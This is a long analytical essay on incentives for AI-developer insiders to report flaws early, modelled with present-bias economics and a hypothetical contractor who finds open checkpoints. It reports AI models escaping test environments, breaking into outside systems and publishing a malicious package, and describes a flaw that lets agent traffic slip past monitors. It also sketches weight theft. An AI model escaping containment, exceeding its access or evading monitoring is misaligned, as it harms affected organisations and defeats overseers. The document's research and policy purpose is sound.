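# Incentives for insiders to report vulnerabilities early during AI development

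## Who the insiders are and what they can do with a flaw

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on thousands of people to train, test and guard those models before their public release. Some of these people find faults, such as an account that opens files it should not, a model that gives dangerous help, or a safety rule that nobody followed. What they do next depends partly on money and timing. The company may pay for a report, a government may pay or promise not to punish, and a criminal buyer may pay more than either. Most of what researchers know about such incentives comes from the bug bounties that software firms pay to outside hackers and the awards that governments pay to whistleblowers, both of which are older practices. Almost nobody has measured how the staff of AI developers respond to either.

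### Insiders

An insider is an employee or contractor whose access to an AI system under development lets them see flaws that outsiders cannot. Insiders include the researchers who train models, the engineers who run the computing clusters and the security staff. Developers also hire testers to attack their models before release (red-teaming), and they use very large numbers of data workers, who talk to models and rate the answers so that the developer can train on the ratings. Discussions of whistleblowing tend to leave out data workers, despite their numbers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic, had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026.

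Outside evaluators can be insiders too, if the developer gives them enough access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators get roughly the access of an employee to systems, staff and documents. In the first of these, in March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. One of the flaws they found was that changing a single software setting would cause the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which the monitors would then probably not examine. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Evaluators have different incentives from engineers because their job is to find and report flaws, which most other insiders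 must interrupt their work to do.

Insiders also see new systems sooner. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems exist first inside the company that builds them, where staff may use them well before any customer does. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal to developers, goes further and describes employees as "often the first—and potentially only" people in a position to spot a danger. Employees are in that position, but they may not recognise a fault when they see one, since most of them see only a small piece of the system.

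### Three kinds of flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. It reserves "incident" for an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. For insiders, it helps to separate three kinds of flaw: security vulnerabilities, dangerous model behaviour or failed safeguards, and breaches of the developer's own safety procedures.

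Anthropic learned of a security vulnerability from an outside tip in April 2026. The Next Web reports that a few workers at outside firms that label data for the company had used the vulnerability to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. With the key, they reached models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The path had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

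The example of a failed safeguard comes from the same platforms. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. For eleven months, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the classifiers and the logging for all the data workers' traffic, so there was no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

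One example of a breach of procedure is OpenAI's violation of its rule against grading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards the model for how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. OpenAI graded chains of thought by accident in training runs for several released models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered this after building a detector for the error and running it over earlier training runs. A breach like this falls slightly outside the definition in *FLARE-AI* because the violation has already happened, but the person who notices it faces the same decision.

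### Four choices

An insider who finds a flaw can report it now, wait, stay silent, or exploit or sell it.

Early disclosure means reporting a flaw soon after finding it, while the developer can still fix it easily and before it causes harm. The insider faces the downsides immediately, such as an evening spent writing the report, an irritated manager, and perhaps an awkward admission about where they were looking. Any reward comes later. People who give extra weight to what they feel now (economists call this present bias) will tend to put the report off.

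Insiders may also delay a report deliberately, because a flaw can look more serious, and so earn a larger reward, once they have worked out everything it allows or once the model is in public use. But waiting carries pre-emption risk, which is the chance that someone else finds or reports the flaw first and the insider gets nothing.

Silence is the hardest choice to study because an insider who noticed a flaw and said nothing looks exactly like one who never noticed it. This means silence can rarely be counted by researchers or punished by companies. Many insiders who stay silent probably meant only to wait at first.

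The outside option is what the insider could gain by exploiting or selling the flaw. The contractors with the API key took a modest version of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite a warning from Anthropic that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) on a black market. They are writing about outsiders, but an insider may have more to sell, since credentials and the model itself can be within reach.

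### Channels

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* lists three possible recipients of a disclosure: the employer, a government body, and the public, meaning anyone outside the company and the relevant authorities, including the press. The first is an internal channel and the others are external. Internal channels range from telling a manager to following a formal procedure. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the framework through a "Raising Concerns Policy". Embedded evaluators might have a separate channel that goes to a senior safety employee and then to the board or a government body.

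Most insiders seem to raise their concerns internally first. In AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*, a collection of named cases, the majority did so, and most cases then went on to regulators. The finding about regulators needs care. A flaw that a company fixes quickly after an internal report never becomes a named case, so the collection over-represents reports that went badly.

The channels built for outside researchers are patchy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies selling AI products and found that 36% had no channel. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous, a drawback for anyone who could lose their job for reporting. Contractors also have to worry about legal protection. According to *The California Report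 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whether whistleblower protections should cover them is still a central question.

### Why early matters

How much a delay costs depends on where the model is in its development.

Before a training run starts, a developer can fix a faulty training set-up by changing some code. Once the run is under way, the model has learned from the fault, and the developer must either retrain from the point where the fault entered or accept the result. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of Anthropic's Mythos model to the reward function, the part of training that scores what the model does. The error went unnoticed for so long that it affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The post also warns that if a developer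 uses such models to start off the reasoning of their successors, the successors could inherit part of the problem. How much damage such errors do is uncertain. OpenAI investigated a similar mistake of its own and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer uses the model for its own research and coding. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable weaknesses into code or poison the training data of later models. The developer can still undo all of this in principle, but it now has to search for the damage in many places, which can be an enormous task.

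Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave an idea of the scale. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a statement quoted in the paper on embedded assessments, OpenAI later wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The full search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (Stan, 2026). The same outside partner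 had built all four evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three break-ins to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. A contractor there was therefore well placed to see the fault, and one early report might have spared Anthropic most of the search. It might also have prevented harm that a search could not undo, since one of the models had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

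If a model stays on the developer's own servers and customers reach it over the internet, the developer can usually still fix a flaw after release, though doing so is expensive and embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company can usually implement a fix once it learns of a jailbreak. It can also withdraw the model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June 2026 to comply with a government directive, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. But the developer cannot undo what users did with the flaw in the meantime.

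A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines. Once a developer releases the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards more easily than with a hosted model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Reporting a flaw after the release can warn people, but it cannot lead to a repair of the copies already in circulation.

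Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as releasing them, but it can happen before any planned release. Once training has produced weights worth stealing, a flaw that exposes them can lead at any time to a theft that cannot be undone, even at a developer that never meant to publish them.

### Bounties, awards and immunity

A bug bounty is money that a system's owner pays for a valid report of a flaw in it. The owner publishes rules on which systems and flaws count, and pays researchers according to how serious it judges the flaws they report to be. Some companies have only a disclosure policy, which tells researchers how to report flaws and may offer them credit but no money.

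A public authority pays whistleblower awards for information about wrongdoing. The award is usually a percentage of the penalty the authority collects, and often requires the penalty to exceed a set minimum. A whistleblower therefore receives no award if there is no penalty, and otherwise receives it only after the case is over.

A promise of immunity removes a punishment rather than paying a reward. Companies offer a version called safe harbour, in which they promise not to take legal action against researchers who break into their systems within the published rules. Authorities offer another version, leniency, to people or firms that took part in wrongdoing and come forward. The first to confess typically gets the best terms. Both can matter to an insider who found a flaw by going somewhere without permission.

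Bounties deal with flaws, while awards and leniency deal with wrongdoing, and this difference affects how far evidence about one applies to the other. A flaw may be nobody's fault, and the owner often wants to hear about it. Wrongdoing has a culprit who wants it kept quiet, so the insider usually has to report it to someone with authority over the culprit. Bounty records also describe mostly outsiders, who risk little by reporting, while award records describe mostly insiders, who may risk their careers.

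Insiders at an AI developer may lack legal protection when they report a flaw, and the developer may not welcome the report. Many of the flaws that worry people most break no law. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on proposed whistleblower protections, notes that some actions posing serious risks to public safety "may not violate any existing laws". In a 2024 open letter quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, current and former employees of AI companies complained that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to leave reports unacknowledged, since a written record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

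### A contractor, eight weeks before a release

A hypothetical case illustrates these choices. A contractor helps run the cluster on which a developer is training its next model. Eight weeks before the planned release, she notices a fault in the access controls. Her account should give her access only to the tools that schedule computing jobs, but it also lets her into the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. She can read them and apparently could overwrite them. Nobody asked her to check permissions, and as far as she knows, nobody else has noticed the fault.

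If a contractor reports a permissions fault today, an engineer can probably correct it in an afternoon, and the security team can check the access logs to see who else has used it. But she will have to explain why she opened a directory unrelated to her task. Her contract is up for renewal, and the people she would embarrass have a say in it.

She could wait until the renewal goes through, or until she can show more fully what an intruder could do and ask for more money. She could also say nothing and let the contract end. If she waits, another contractor with the same permissions might report first. Each week of training also adds checkpoints that someone could have altered, so the developer will have more of the model to distrust when it learns of the flaw. If she waits past the release, the developer may have to choose between withdrawing the model from customers and leaving it up while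 the checks run.

Or she could copy the checkpoints and look for a buyer. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues write that attackers might use compromised access of this sort to steal the weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. A developer's defences may not stop her. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections for model weights against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and says openly that sophisticated insiders are out of scope.

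## Theory: when an insider reports, waits or exploits

The contractor who found the open checkpoints can report them, which means an unpleasant week now and perhaps money in a few months, or sell what she found to a buyer who might pay at once. Economists have a standard model for choices like this and a well-known amendment for people who put things off. They developed both to explain decisions such as saving for retirement, so applying them to a flaw in an AI system requires some invented numbers and quite a few assumptions.

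### Discounting and present bias

Paul Samuelson proposed the standard model in 1937, when he was a graduate student. As Wang, Li and colleagues recount in *Measuring time preference* (2025), he collapsed all the reasons people have for preferring the present into a single constant rate. A person multiplies a benefit one week away by a factor δ (delta) a little below 1, a benefit two weeks away by δ², and so on. If u₀ stands for how good or bad this week is, u₁ for next week and so on, the person tries to make this sum as large as possible:

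U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Economists call this exponential discounting. A weekly δ of 0.999 amounts to discounting the future by about 5% a year.

An exponential discounter has no reason to postpone a report that is worth making. Waiting a week delays both the downsides of reporting and the reward, so a report with a net value of 10 today is worth 9.99 if she plans it for next week. She might decide never to report because the reward is too small or too far off. But if nothing changes, she won't plan to report next week and then put it off for another week.

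Real people do this all the time. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), imagine asking someone in February to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Virtually everyone would pick the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most people would rather put the work off, even though it now takes an hour longer. This is present bias, and the usual way to write it down comes from Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), who borrowed the formula from a model of how one generation cares about the next:

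U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The new factor β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and applies once to everything in the future. Moving a cost from today to next week multiplies its weight by βδ, while moving it from week 10 to week 11 multiplies it only by δ. So a person can sincerely prefer week 10 to week 11, then prefer week 11 once week 10 arrives.

Much depends on whether people foresee their own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person naive if she believes she will have no present bias in future, and sophisticated if she predicts her future bias exactly. In their example, someone must give up one of the next four Saturdays to write a report for work, while the local cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, in that order. With no present bias, he writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. If he has a β of one half and is naive, he puts it off every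 week and misses the best film. If he has the same β but is sophisticated, he writes it on the second Saturday, because he knows he would put it off again on the third.

### Why the contractor keeps putting it off

Suppose that reporting the permissions fault is as bad for the contractor as losing $10,000. She has to write it up, explain why she opened the directory and annoy the people who decide on her contract, and she feels all of this now. The developer pays a bounty of $20,000 some weeks later. Let β be 0.7 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1.

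Reporting today is worth 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 to her, so she would report if today were her only chance. But planning to report next week is worth 0.7 × (20 − 10) = 7, because she discounts the cost as well as the benefit when both are in the future. So she plans to report next week. Next week the numbers are the same, and if she is naive she makes the same plan again, so she never reports even though she never decides to keep quiet.

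The gap between the two options is c(1 − β) = 3, where c is the cost of reporting. It doesn't depend on the reward. With a bounty of 50 she compares 25 with 28, and with a bounty of 200 she compares 130 with 133. In a later paper, *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin reach the same conclusion for a more general model. Whether a person ever finishes a task depends on how its immediate cost compares with what she loses by a brief delay, and very little on the long-run benefit.

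This result depends on the assumption that the naive contractor loses nothing by waiting a week. Ordinary impatience barely changes it. At a discount rate of about 5% a year, the bounty would have to reach roughly 4.3 million dollars before the interest lost in a week was enough to make her report today. The size of the reward still determines whether she would ever report. If it is below about 14.3 (the cost divided by β), reporting today is worth less to her than never reporting, so she would not report even if today were her last chance.

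Self-knowledge helps when delay is risky. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that somebody else reports the fault first, and that the bounty closes when the model is released in eight weeks. Either contractor would report on the last day, because reporting then is worth 4 to her and missing the deadline is worth nothing. A sophisticated contractor knows this and will wait for the last day if it is up to five weeks away, because waiting five weeks is worth 7 × 0.9⁵, or about 4.1. Waiting six weeks is worth only 3.7, so she would rather report immediately. She therefore reports two weeks from now, six weeks before release. The naive contractor keeps putting off the report until the last day, by which time there is a 57% chance that someone else has reported the fault. If the bounty had no closing date, she would keep waiting until someone else found it.

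Most people are probably somewhere between sophisticated and naive, and even slight naivety can cause long delays. Suppose the contractor faces the same 10% weekly risk with no closing date, and knows she is present-biased but believes that her β will be 0.75 in future. She then expects to wait at most four more weeks, which she can tolerate. She expects the same thing every week, so she keeps delaying. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, however small, there is some situation in which the person delays forever. Contrary to the theory, the sophisticated participants in an experiment by Cerrone and Lades (2017), reported in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, did their task later than the naive ones.

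A β of 0.7 may also be low. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that puts β between 0.90 and 0.99 for tasks involving effort. At 0.95, the contractor's gap shrinks from 3 to 0.5. A naive person would still delay forever if waiting carried no penalty, but a much smaller incentive would get her to act.

Offering her a choice of reports can make things worse. Suppose she could send a two-line note, which takes effort she values at 1 and earns 8, or a full write-up showing what an intruder could do, which takes effort she values at 10 and earns 20. The weekly pre-emption risk is again 10%. If the developer accepts only notes, sending one is worth 4.6 to her today and 4.4 if she plans to send it next week, so she sends it today. If it accepts both, she plans to do the full write-up next week, which is worth 6.3 to her now, and sends nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin also found in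 their model that adding an attractive option can turn someone who would have acted at once into someone who never acts. Engineers who want to understand a flaw properly before reporting it may be especially prone to this.

### What would get her to report today

Anything that closes the gap of 3 will do. These are the values that a naive contractor with a β of 0.7 and a cost of 10 would compare under different terms, in thousands of dollars:

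| Terms | Report today | Plan to report next week |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 20, paid later | 4 | 7 |
| Bounty of 50, paid later | 25 | 28 |
| Bounty of 20, paid on the day of the report | 10 | 7 |
| Bounty of 20, falling by 5 each week | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bounty of 20, and today is the last day | 4 | 0 |
| Bounty of 20, 45% weekly pre-emption risk | 4 | 3.9 |
| Bounty of 50, 15% weekly pre-emption risk | 25 | 23.8 |

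Same-day payment works if the contractor feels the reward on the day the money arrives, because β then doesn't discount it. But she may not feel it that day, since a few thousand dollars in a bank account is money to spend later, and the meta-analysis that Reddinger cites found no present bias for money. If she feels the reward only when she spends it, β discounts the bounty whenever the developer pays it, and same-day payment makes her no more likely to report. Quick thanks from the security team, or quick assurance that she isn't in trouble, might do more, since she would feel those at once.

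A falling bounty must drop by at least c(1 − β)/β a week to get a naive person to report right away, because she thinks she would delay by only one week. Here that is about 4.3, or more than a fifth of the original bounty. A much smaller drop is enough for a sophisticated person. If the bounty fell by just 1 a week, she would work out that not reporting today meant waiting five weeks, so she would report today.

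With a deadline, she must choose between 4 for reporting and nothing, so she reports. A naive insider still won't report before the last day, so a distant deadline does little to make reports earlier. The developer also doesn't know when she found the flaw. *Inter-Temporal Reward Strategies in the Presence of Strategic Ethical Hackers* (Hou, Wang and Zeng, 2024) describes the same problem with outside researchers. A rule such as "within seven days of discovery" therefore relies on her honesty, unless access logs show when she first opened the directory. A calendar date, such as the start of a training run, avoids this problem.

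A larger bounty does make the insider report sooner if she thinks someone else might report first. Being beaten loses her the reward but also saves her the effort of reporting, so a weekly risk p of being beaten reduces the value of waiting from β(R − c) to (1 − p)β(R − c), where R is the bounty. She reports today if p is at least c(1 − β) divided by β(R − c). That threshold is 43% a week for a bounty of 20, which is hard to imagine for a fault that only a handful of people could see, but 11% for a bounty of 50. If she would learn that she had been beaten only after writing her own report, the thresholds fall to 21% and 9%, because by waiting she might also waste the effort of writing it.

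An insider responds to the risk she perceives that someone else will report a flaw first, which may differ from the actual risk. If she believes that nobody else can see the flaw, she will behave as if the risk were zero, even if three colleagues are drafting reports. AI tools that search for flaws may be raising the actual risk, but they will make her act sooner only if she knows about them.

### Awards that grow with the harm

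The contractor so far has wanted to report but kept putting it off. An insider with no present bias may also wait, to get a larger award. Government awards rise with the penalty, which tends to grow with the harm.

Ignore the cost of reporting for a moment. Let the award grow by a fraction g each month, let r be the monthly discount rate and p the monthly chance that someone else reports first. An award of A today becomes A(1 + g) next month, with probability 1 − p, and she discounts it by 1 + r. She waits if

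(1 + g)(1 − p) / (1 + r) > 1,

which for small rates means roughly that she waits as long as g is greater than r + p. If the award grows by 10% a month, the discount rate is 1% and the pre-emption risk is 5%, then waiting a month turns an award of 100 into something worth 103.5 today, and she waits. If the pre-emption risk is 12%, it is worth only 95.8 and she reports.

An award can't grow by 10% a month forever. If it starts at $100,000 and rises by $10,000 a month, its percentage growth shrinks over time. An insider who faces a 5% monthly risk of pre-emption waits six months, until the award reaches $160,000. Waiting a seventh month would give her a 95% chance of $170,000, worth $159,900 after discounting, so she reports at month six. By then the harm behind the award has grown by 60%.

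Raising the whole award changes none of this, because an award of 30% of the penalty grows at the same rate as one of 10%. Present bias hardly matters either, since β applies equally to a payment two years away and one two years and a month away.

Reporting costs give the insider more reason to wait. With a pre-emption risk of 12%, she reports today if reporting costs her nothing. If it also costs her 60 in lost career prospects, her net gain is 40 today and 50 next month. The discount and the risk reduce next month's gain to 43.6, which is still more than 40, so she waits. A 10% rise in the award is a 25% rise in what she keeps. This is one way to see an argument in *Whistle Blowing* (Depoorter and De Mot, 2004), a study of the US False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of what they recover. Depoorter and De Mot argue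 that tying rewards to the recovery lets fraud continue for too long, and that competition between whistleblowers cannot fully fix this because stigma and lost job prospects discourage them from reporting.

Authorities often pay an award only if the penalty exceeds a minimum (the eligibility threshold), which gives an insider a stronger reason to wait. Suppose the authority pays 20% of the whole penalty if it is above 1,000, and the likely penalty today is 800, growing by 10% a month. She would get nothing for reporting today. In three months the penalty will pass the threshold, and even with a 12% monthly pre-emption risk, that future award is worth about 141 to her now. Competition does little to encourage earlier reporting below the threshold, because anyone else motivated by the award is also waiting for the penalty to pass it. The interviews and experiments in *Making Crime Pay*, a study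 of the timing of external whistleblowing, suggest that some managers do delay in this way.

Bounties also grow if the company raises its rates. Microsoft lifted the top award in one of its programmes from 15,000 to 50,000 dollars in 2019, so anyone who had held back a qualifying bug would have more than tripled their reward. Hou and colleagues model a programme that runs before a product's release, with a regular reward in the first period and a higher one in the second. A hacker who finds a bug early compares the regular reward with the higher one multiplied by the chance that nobody else reports the bug first. With rewards of 10 and 15, waiting has the higher expected reward if that chance is above two thirds. They find that more skilled hackers are more likely to delay, presumably because their rivals are less likely to find the same bug. An insider is in an even better position to wait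 than a skilled outsider, since only the few people who share her access could report it before her.

If she knows that one of those few has also seen the flaw, the result can reverse. If two contractors each know that the other has noticed it, neither can safely wait until month six, because the other would do better to report in month five, and the same reasoning makes month five unsafe too. *Corporate Leniency in a Dynamic World* (Gärtner, 2013) models a version of this with two firms that have fixed prices together and can each reduce their fine by confessing first. The chance that the authorities catch them moves up and down at random. Each firm worries that this chance will rise to a level at which the other would confess regardless, so it wants to confess just before that. The other firm anticipates this and wants to confess earlier still. Under some conditions, both end up confessing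 at once, long before they are in any real danger. In the model, treating latecomers harshly may do more to bring this about than being generous to the first firm.

A bounty that pays nothing for a second report already penalizes latecomers as much as a bounty can. The result is hard to carry over because cartel members know who their partners are, while the contractor doesn't know whether anyone else has noticed the fault. Real cartel members don't always hurry to report, either. Gärtner began from the observation that firms seeking leniency in the European Union tended to apply only after a significant delay.

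Some insiders wait because they need time to gather evidence, whatever the size of the award. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), a summary of another model, notes that a case brought to a regulator has to meet a higher standard of proof than a report to a manager, and that the evidence takes time to collect. In that model, raising the external reward makes insiders more likely to report internally up to a point, and less likely beyond it. It is hard to tell an insider who is still collecting documents for a regulator from one who is letting the penalty grow, and the same person may be doing both.

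The waiting rule assumes that nobody penalises the insider for delay, that she can guess how fast the award is growing, and that the growth continues. She should also include in the pre-emption risk the chance that the developer finds and fixes the flaw itself, which would eliminate the reward.

### Selling instead

If the contractor copies the checkpoints and finds a buyer, the order reverses, and she gets the money first and is punished later, if at all. Suppose a buyer offers her 50 on the spot (this and the other figures are made up). She thinks she has a 30% chance of eventually being caught, and she considers the punishment, including the loss of her career, equivalent to losing 200. The expected penalty is 60.

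With no present bias, selling is worth 50 − 60 = −10 to her, so she wouldn't sell even if there were no bounty. With a β of 0.7, selling is worth 50 − 0.7 × 60 = 8, which is more than the 4 she gets from reporting today or the 7 from planning to report next week. So the bias that makes her put off a report can also make her accept a sale she will regret. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a present-biased person will take a reward today even if the later cost is up to 1/β times as large. The contractor would therefore accept 50 now for any expected penalty up to about 71, if she had no better option.

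Here, reporting today beats selling if the bounty is above about 25.7. With a bounty of 22, planning to report next week is worth 8.4 to her, so she turns the buyer down, but when next week comes she doesn't report then either. The checkpoints stay open, and the buyer can still contact her. Paying the original bounty of 20 on the day she reports would make reporting worth 10 to her, compared with 8 for selling, if she feels the benefit of money when it arrives. Better detection would also make reporting more attractive than selling. Raising the chance of catching her from 30% to 33% does about as much as raising the bounty from 20 to 26. But these results depend on what she believes about detection. If she puts the chance at 10%, selling is worth 30 to her even without present bias, and only a bounty of 40 or more would compete.

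Knowing about one's own present bias can help or hurt. O'Donoghue and Rabin reverse their cinema example by giving the person a coupon for one free film over the same four Saturdays, so the pleasure is immediate. Someone with no present bias waits for the best film, worth 13. The naive person gives in one week early and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated person uses the coupon on the first and worst film, because he expects to give in later anyway and sees no point in waiting. An insider who expects the checkpoints to become more valuable as training continues, but doubts her own restraint, might sell an early copy cheaply for much the same reason.

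But unlike the filmgoer, the contractor can remove the temptation. Suppose the buyer won't arrive until next week. A sophisticated contractor knows she would sell then, and today she values that sale at 0.7 × (50 − 60) = −7. Reporting now is worth 4, and she will have nothing to sell once the developer has fixed the fault, so she reports. A naive contractor expects to resist the buyer and report next week, so she waits, but when the buyer arrives she sells.

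These results assume that the sale pays immediately and the punishment comes later. If she needs months to find a buyer she can trust, or can only use the money later, β shrinks the price as well and the sale loses its appeal. The model fits someone with urgent debts better than someone with savings. The calculations also assume that she would either sell or report, but a contractor who had copied the checkpoints could sell the copy and still claim the bounty.

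### Insiders who care about the harm

So far the contractor has cared only about herself, which leaves out a good deal when applied to bug bounties. Hou and colleagues list making the product secure, helping users and building a reputation among hackers' motives besides money, and people who work on AI safety presumably care about safety more than most. Some writers on whistleblowing still think self-interest is the right place to start. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) argues for treating whistleblowing as a rational economic activity, whereas most discussions concentrate on its ethics.

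Concern about harm reduces what an insider gains by waiting. If knowing about the open checkpoints makes the contractor uneasy, and she would pay 3 thousand dollars to avoid a week of that unease, she no longer gains by waiting and reports today. If she is bothered instead by the damage that might follow later, β shrinks that concern too, so it has to be worth about 4.3 thousand dollars a week to have the same effect. The insider with the growing award needs even less concern relative to the sums involved. With an award of 100 and a pre-emption risk of 5%, she gained only 3.5 by waiting a month, so modest concern would make her report at once. For the contractor, selling was worth 8 and planning to report was worth 7, so she would prefer planning to report if she valued her dislike of helping thieves at more than 1.

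Conscience has this effect only if she thinks waiting does harm. A contractor who believes the checkpoints are safe until release, or that the security team must already know about the vulnerability, can care a great deal and still put off her report.

By the same sums, a bounty could backfire. Suppose the contractor's unease is worth 4 a week and the developer offers no money. Reporting today is worth −10 to her and reporting next week is worth −4 − 0.7 × 10 = −11, so she reports today. Now the developer introduces a bounty of 20, and she begins to see the fault as something she can sell to the security team when it suits her. Economists call it "crowding out" when money weakens a moral motive in this way. If her unease falls to 2 a week, reporting today is worth 4 and reporting next week is worth 7 − 2 = 5. She therefore waits, even though she is better off than before and fully intends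 to report.

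## Theory: what a disclosure programme should pay for

A bounty of $20,000 may get the contractor to report the open checkpoints. It may also lead an engineer who sets permissions to take less care, or to leave a checkpoint open on purpose and report it a month later. A developer writing bounty rules or a legislature designing an award therefore has to consider how the reward will affect what people do before there is any flaw to report. Economists have modelled several versions of this problem, though not with AI developers in mind.

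### Paying for early bad news

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model an employer who wants careful work from an employee and also wants to hear early if the work is going badly. The employer first announces what she will pay. The employee then chooses how carefully to work, which she can't observe, and privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. He reports this likelihood to her, perhaps falsely, and she decides whether to cancel. If the project goes ahead, both see how it turns out, and she pays him.

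If the principal doesn't interfere with the project, she can get honest warnings from the agent without paying more than she would have paid for success anyway. He has no reason to lie, because his pay doesn't depend on what he tells her. She can still use a warning, for example to license another technology in case the project fails. But if she responds by cancelling the project, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her only evidence of how carefully he worked. He will also hide bad news unless she pays him for it, and the more she pays for bad news, the less he loses by being careless.

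Suppose a developer earns 30 if a project succeeds and loses 30 if it fails (the numbers are invented). If its engineer works carelessly, the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Careful work costs him 0.5 and makes high chances more likely, which raises the average chance from 50% to 67%. He gets nothing for a failure he didn't warn about. The table gives the lowest pay that keeps him careful and honest under three policies.

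| Policy | Pay for success | Pay for a warning that leads to cancellation | Average pay | Developer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 3.0 | none | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Cancel if the chance of success is below 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Cancel if the chance of success is below 35% | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 9.1 |

Cancelling every project that is more likely to fail than to succeed doubles the pay for success. The developer does better if it promises to cancel only the worst of these projects. Levitt and Snyder prove that this holds in their model whenever the employer wants careful work, and that an employer who can't make such a promise credible may prefer to hear no warnings. The developer could also accept careless work and pay a flat wage, which gives the engineer no reason to hide anything. Its profit would then be 7.5.

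Letting losing projects run is hard to defend when other people bear the losses. If a failure also caused 270 in harm to the public, a project would need at least a 91% chance of success to be worth running, and a developer that counted this harm would have to act on far more warnings.

The conflict between care and candour arises only if the person reporting a flaw could have prevented it. The contractor didn't set the permissions, so paying her gives her no reason to be careless. Levitt and Snyder value independent auditors for the same reason. The engineer who did set the permissions should get less for reporting his own mistake than for making none, but more than he would if somebody else found it.

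The model also assumes that every flaw is eventually discovered, but many never are. Under the last policy in the table, an engineer who knows that his project is flawed earns 1.5 for a warning and nothing if he stays silent and the flaw is exposed. But if half of such flaws stay hidden and the projects pass for successes, silence earns him 2.1 on average, so he keeps quiet.

### Lower penalties for owning up

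*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that announces one penalty for offenders it catches and a lower one for those who confess. Each person decides whether to break the rule and then whether to confess. Suppose the authority catches one in four of the offenders who don't confess and fines them 100, so that staying quiet costs an offender 25 on average. If the fine for confessing is just under 25, offenders will confess. Breaking the rule is hardly any cheaper than before, and the authority saves the expense of investigating people who confess.

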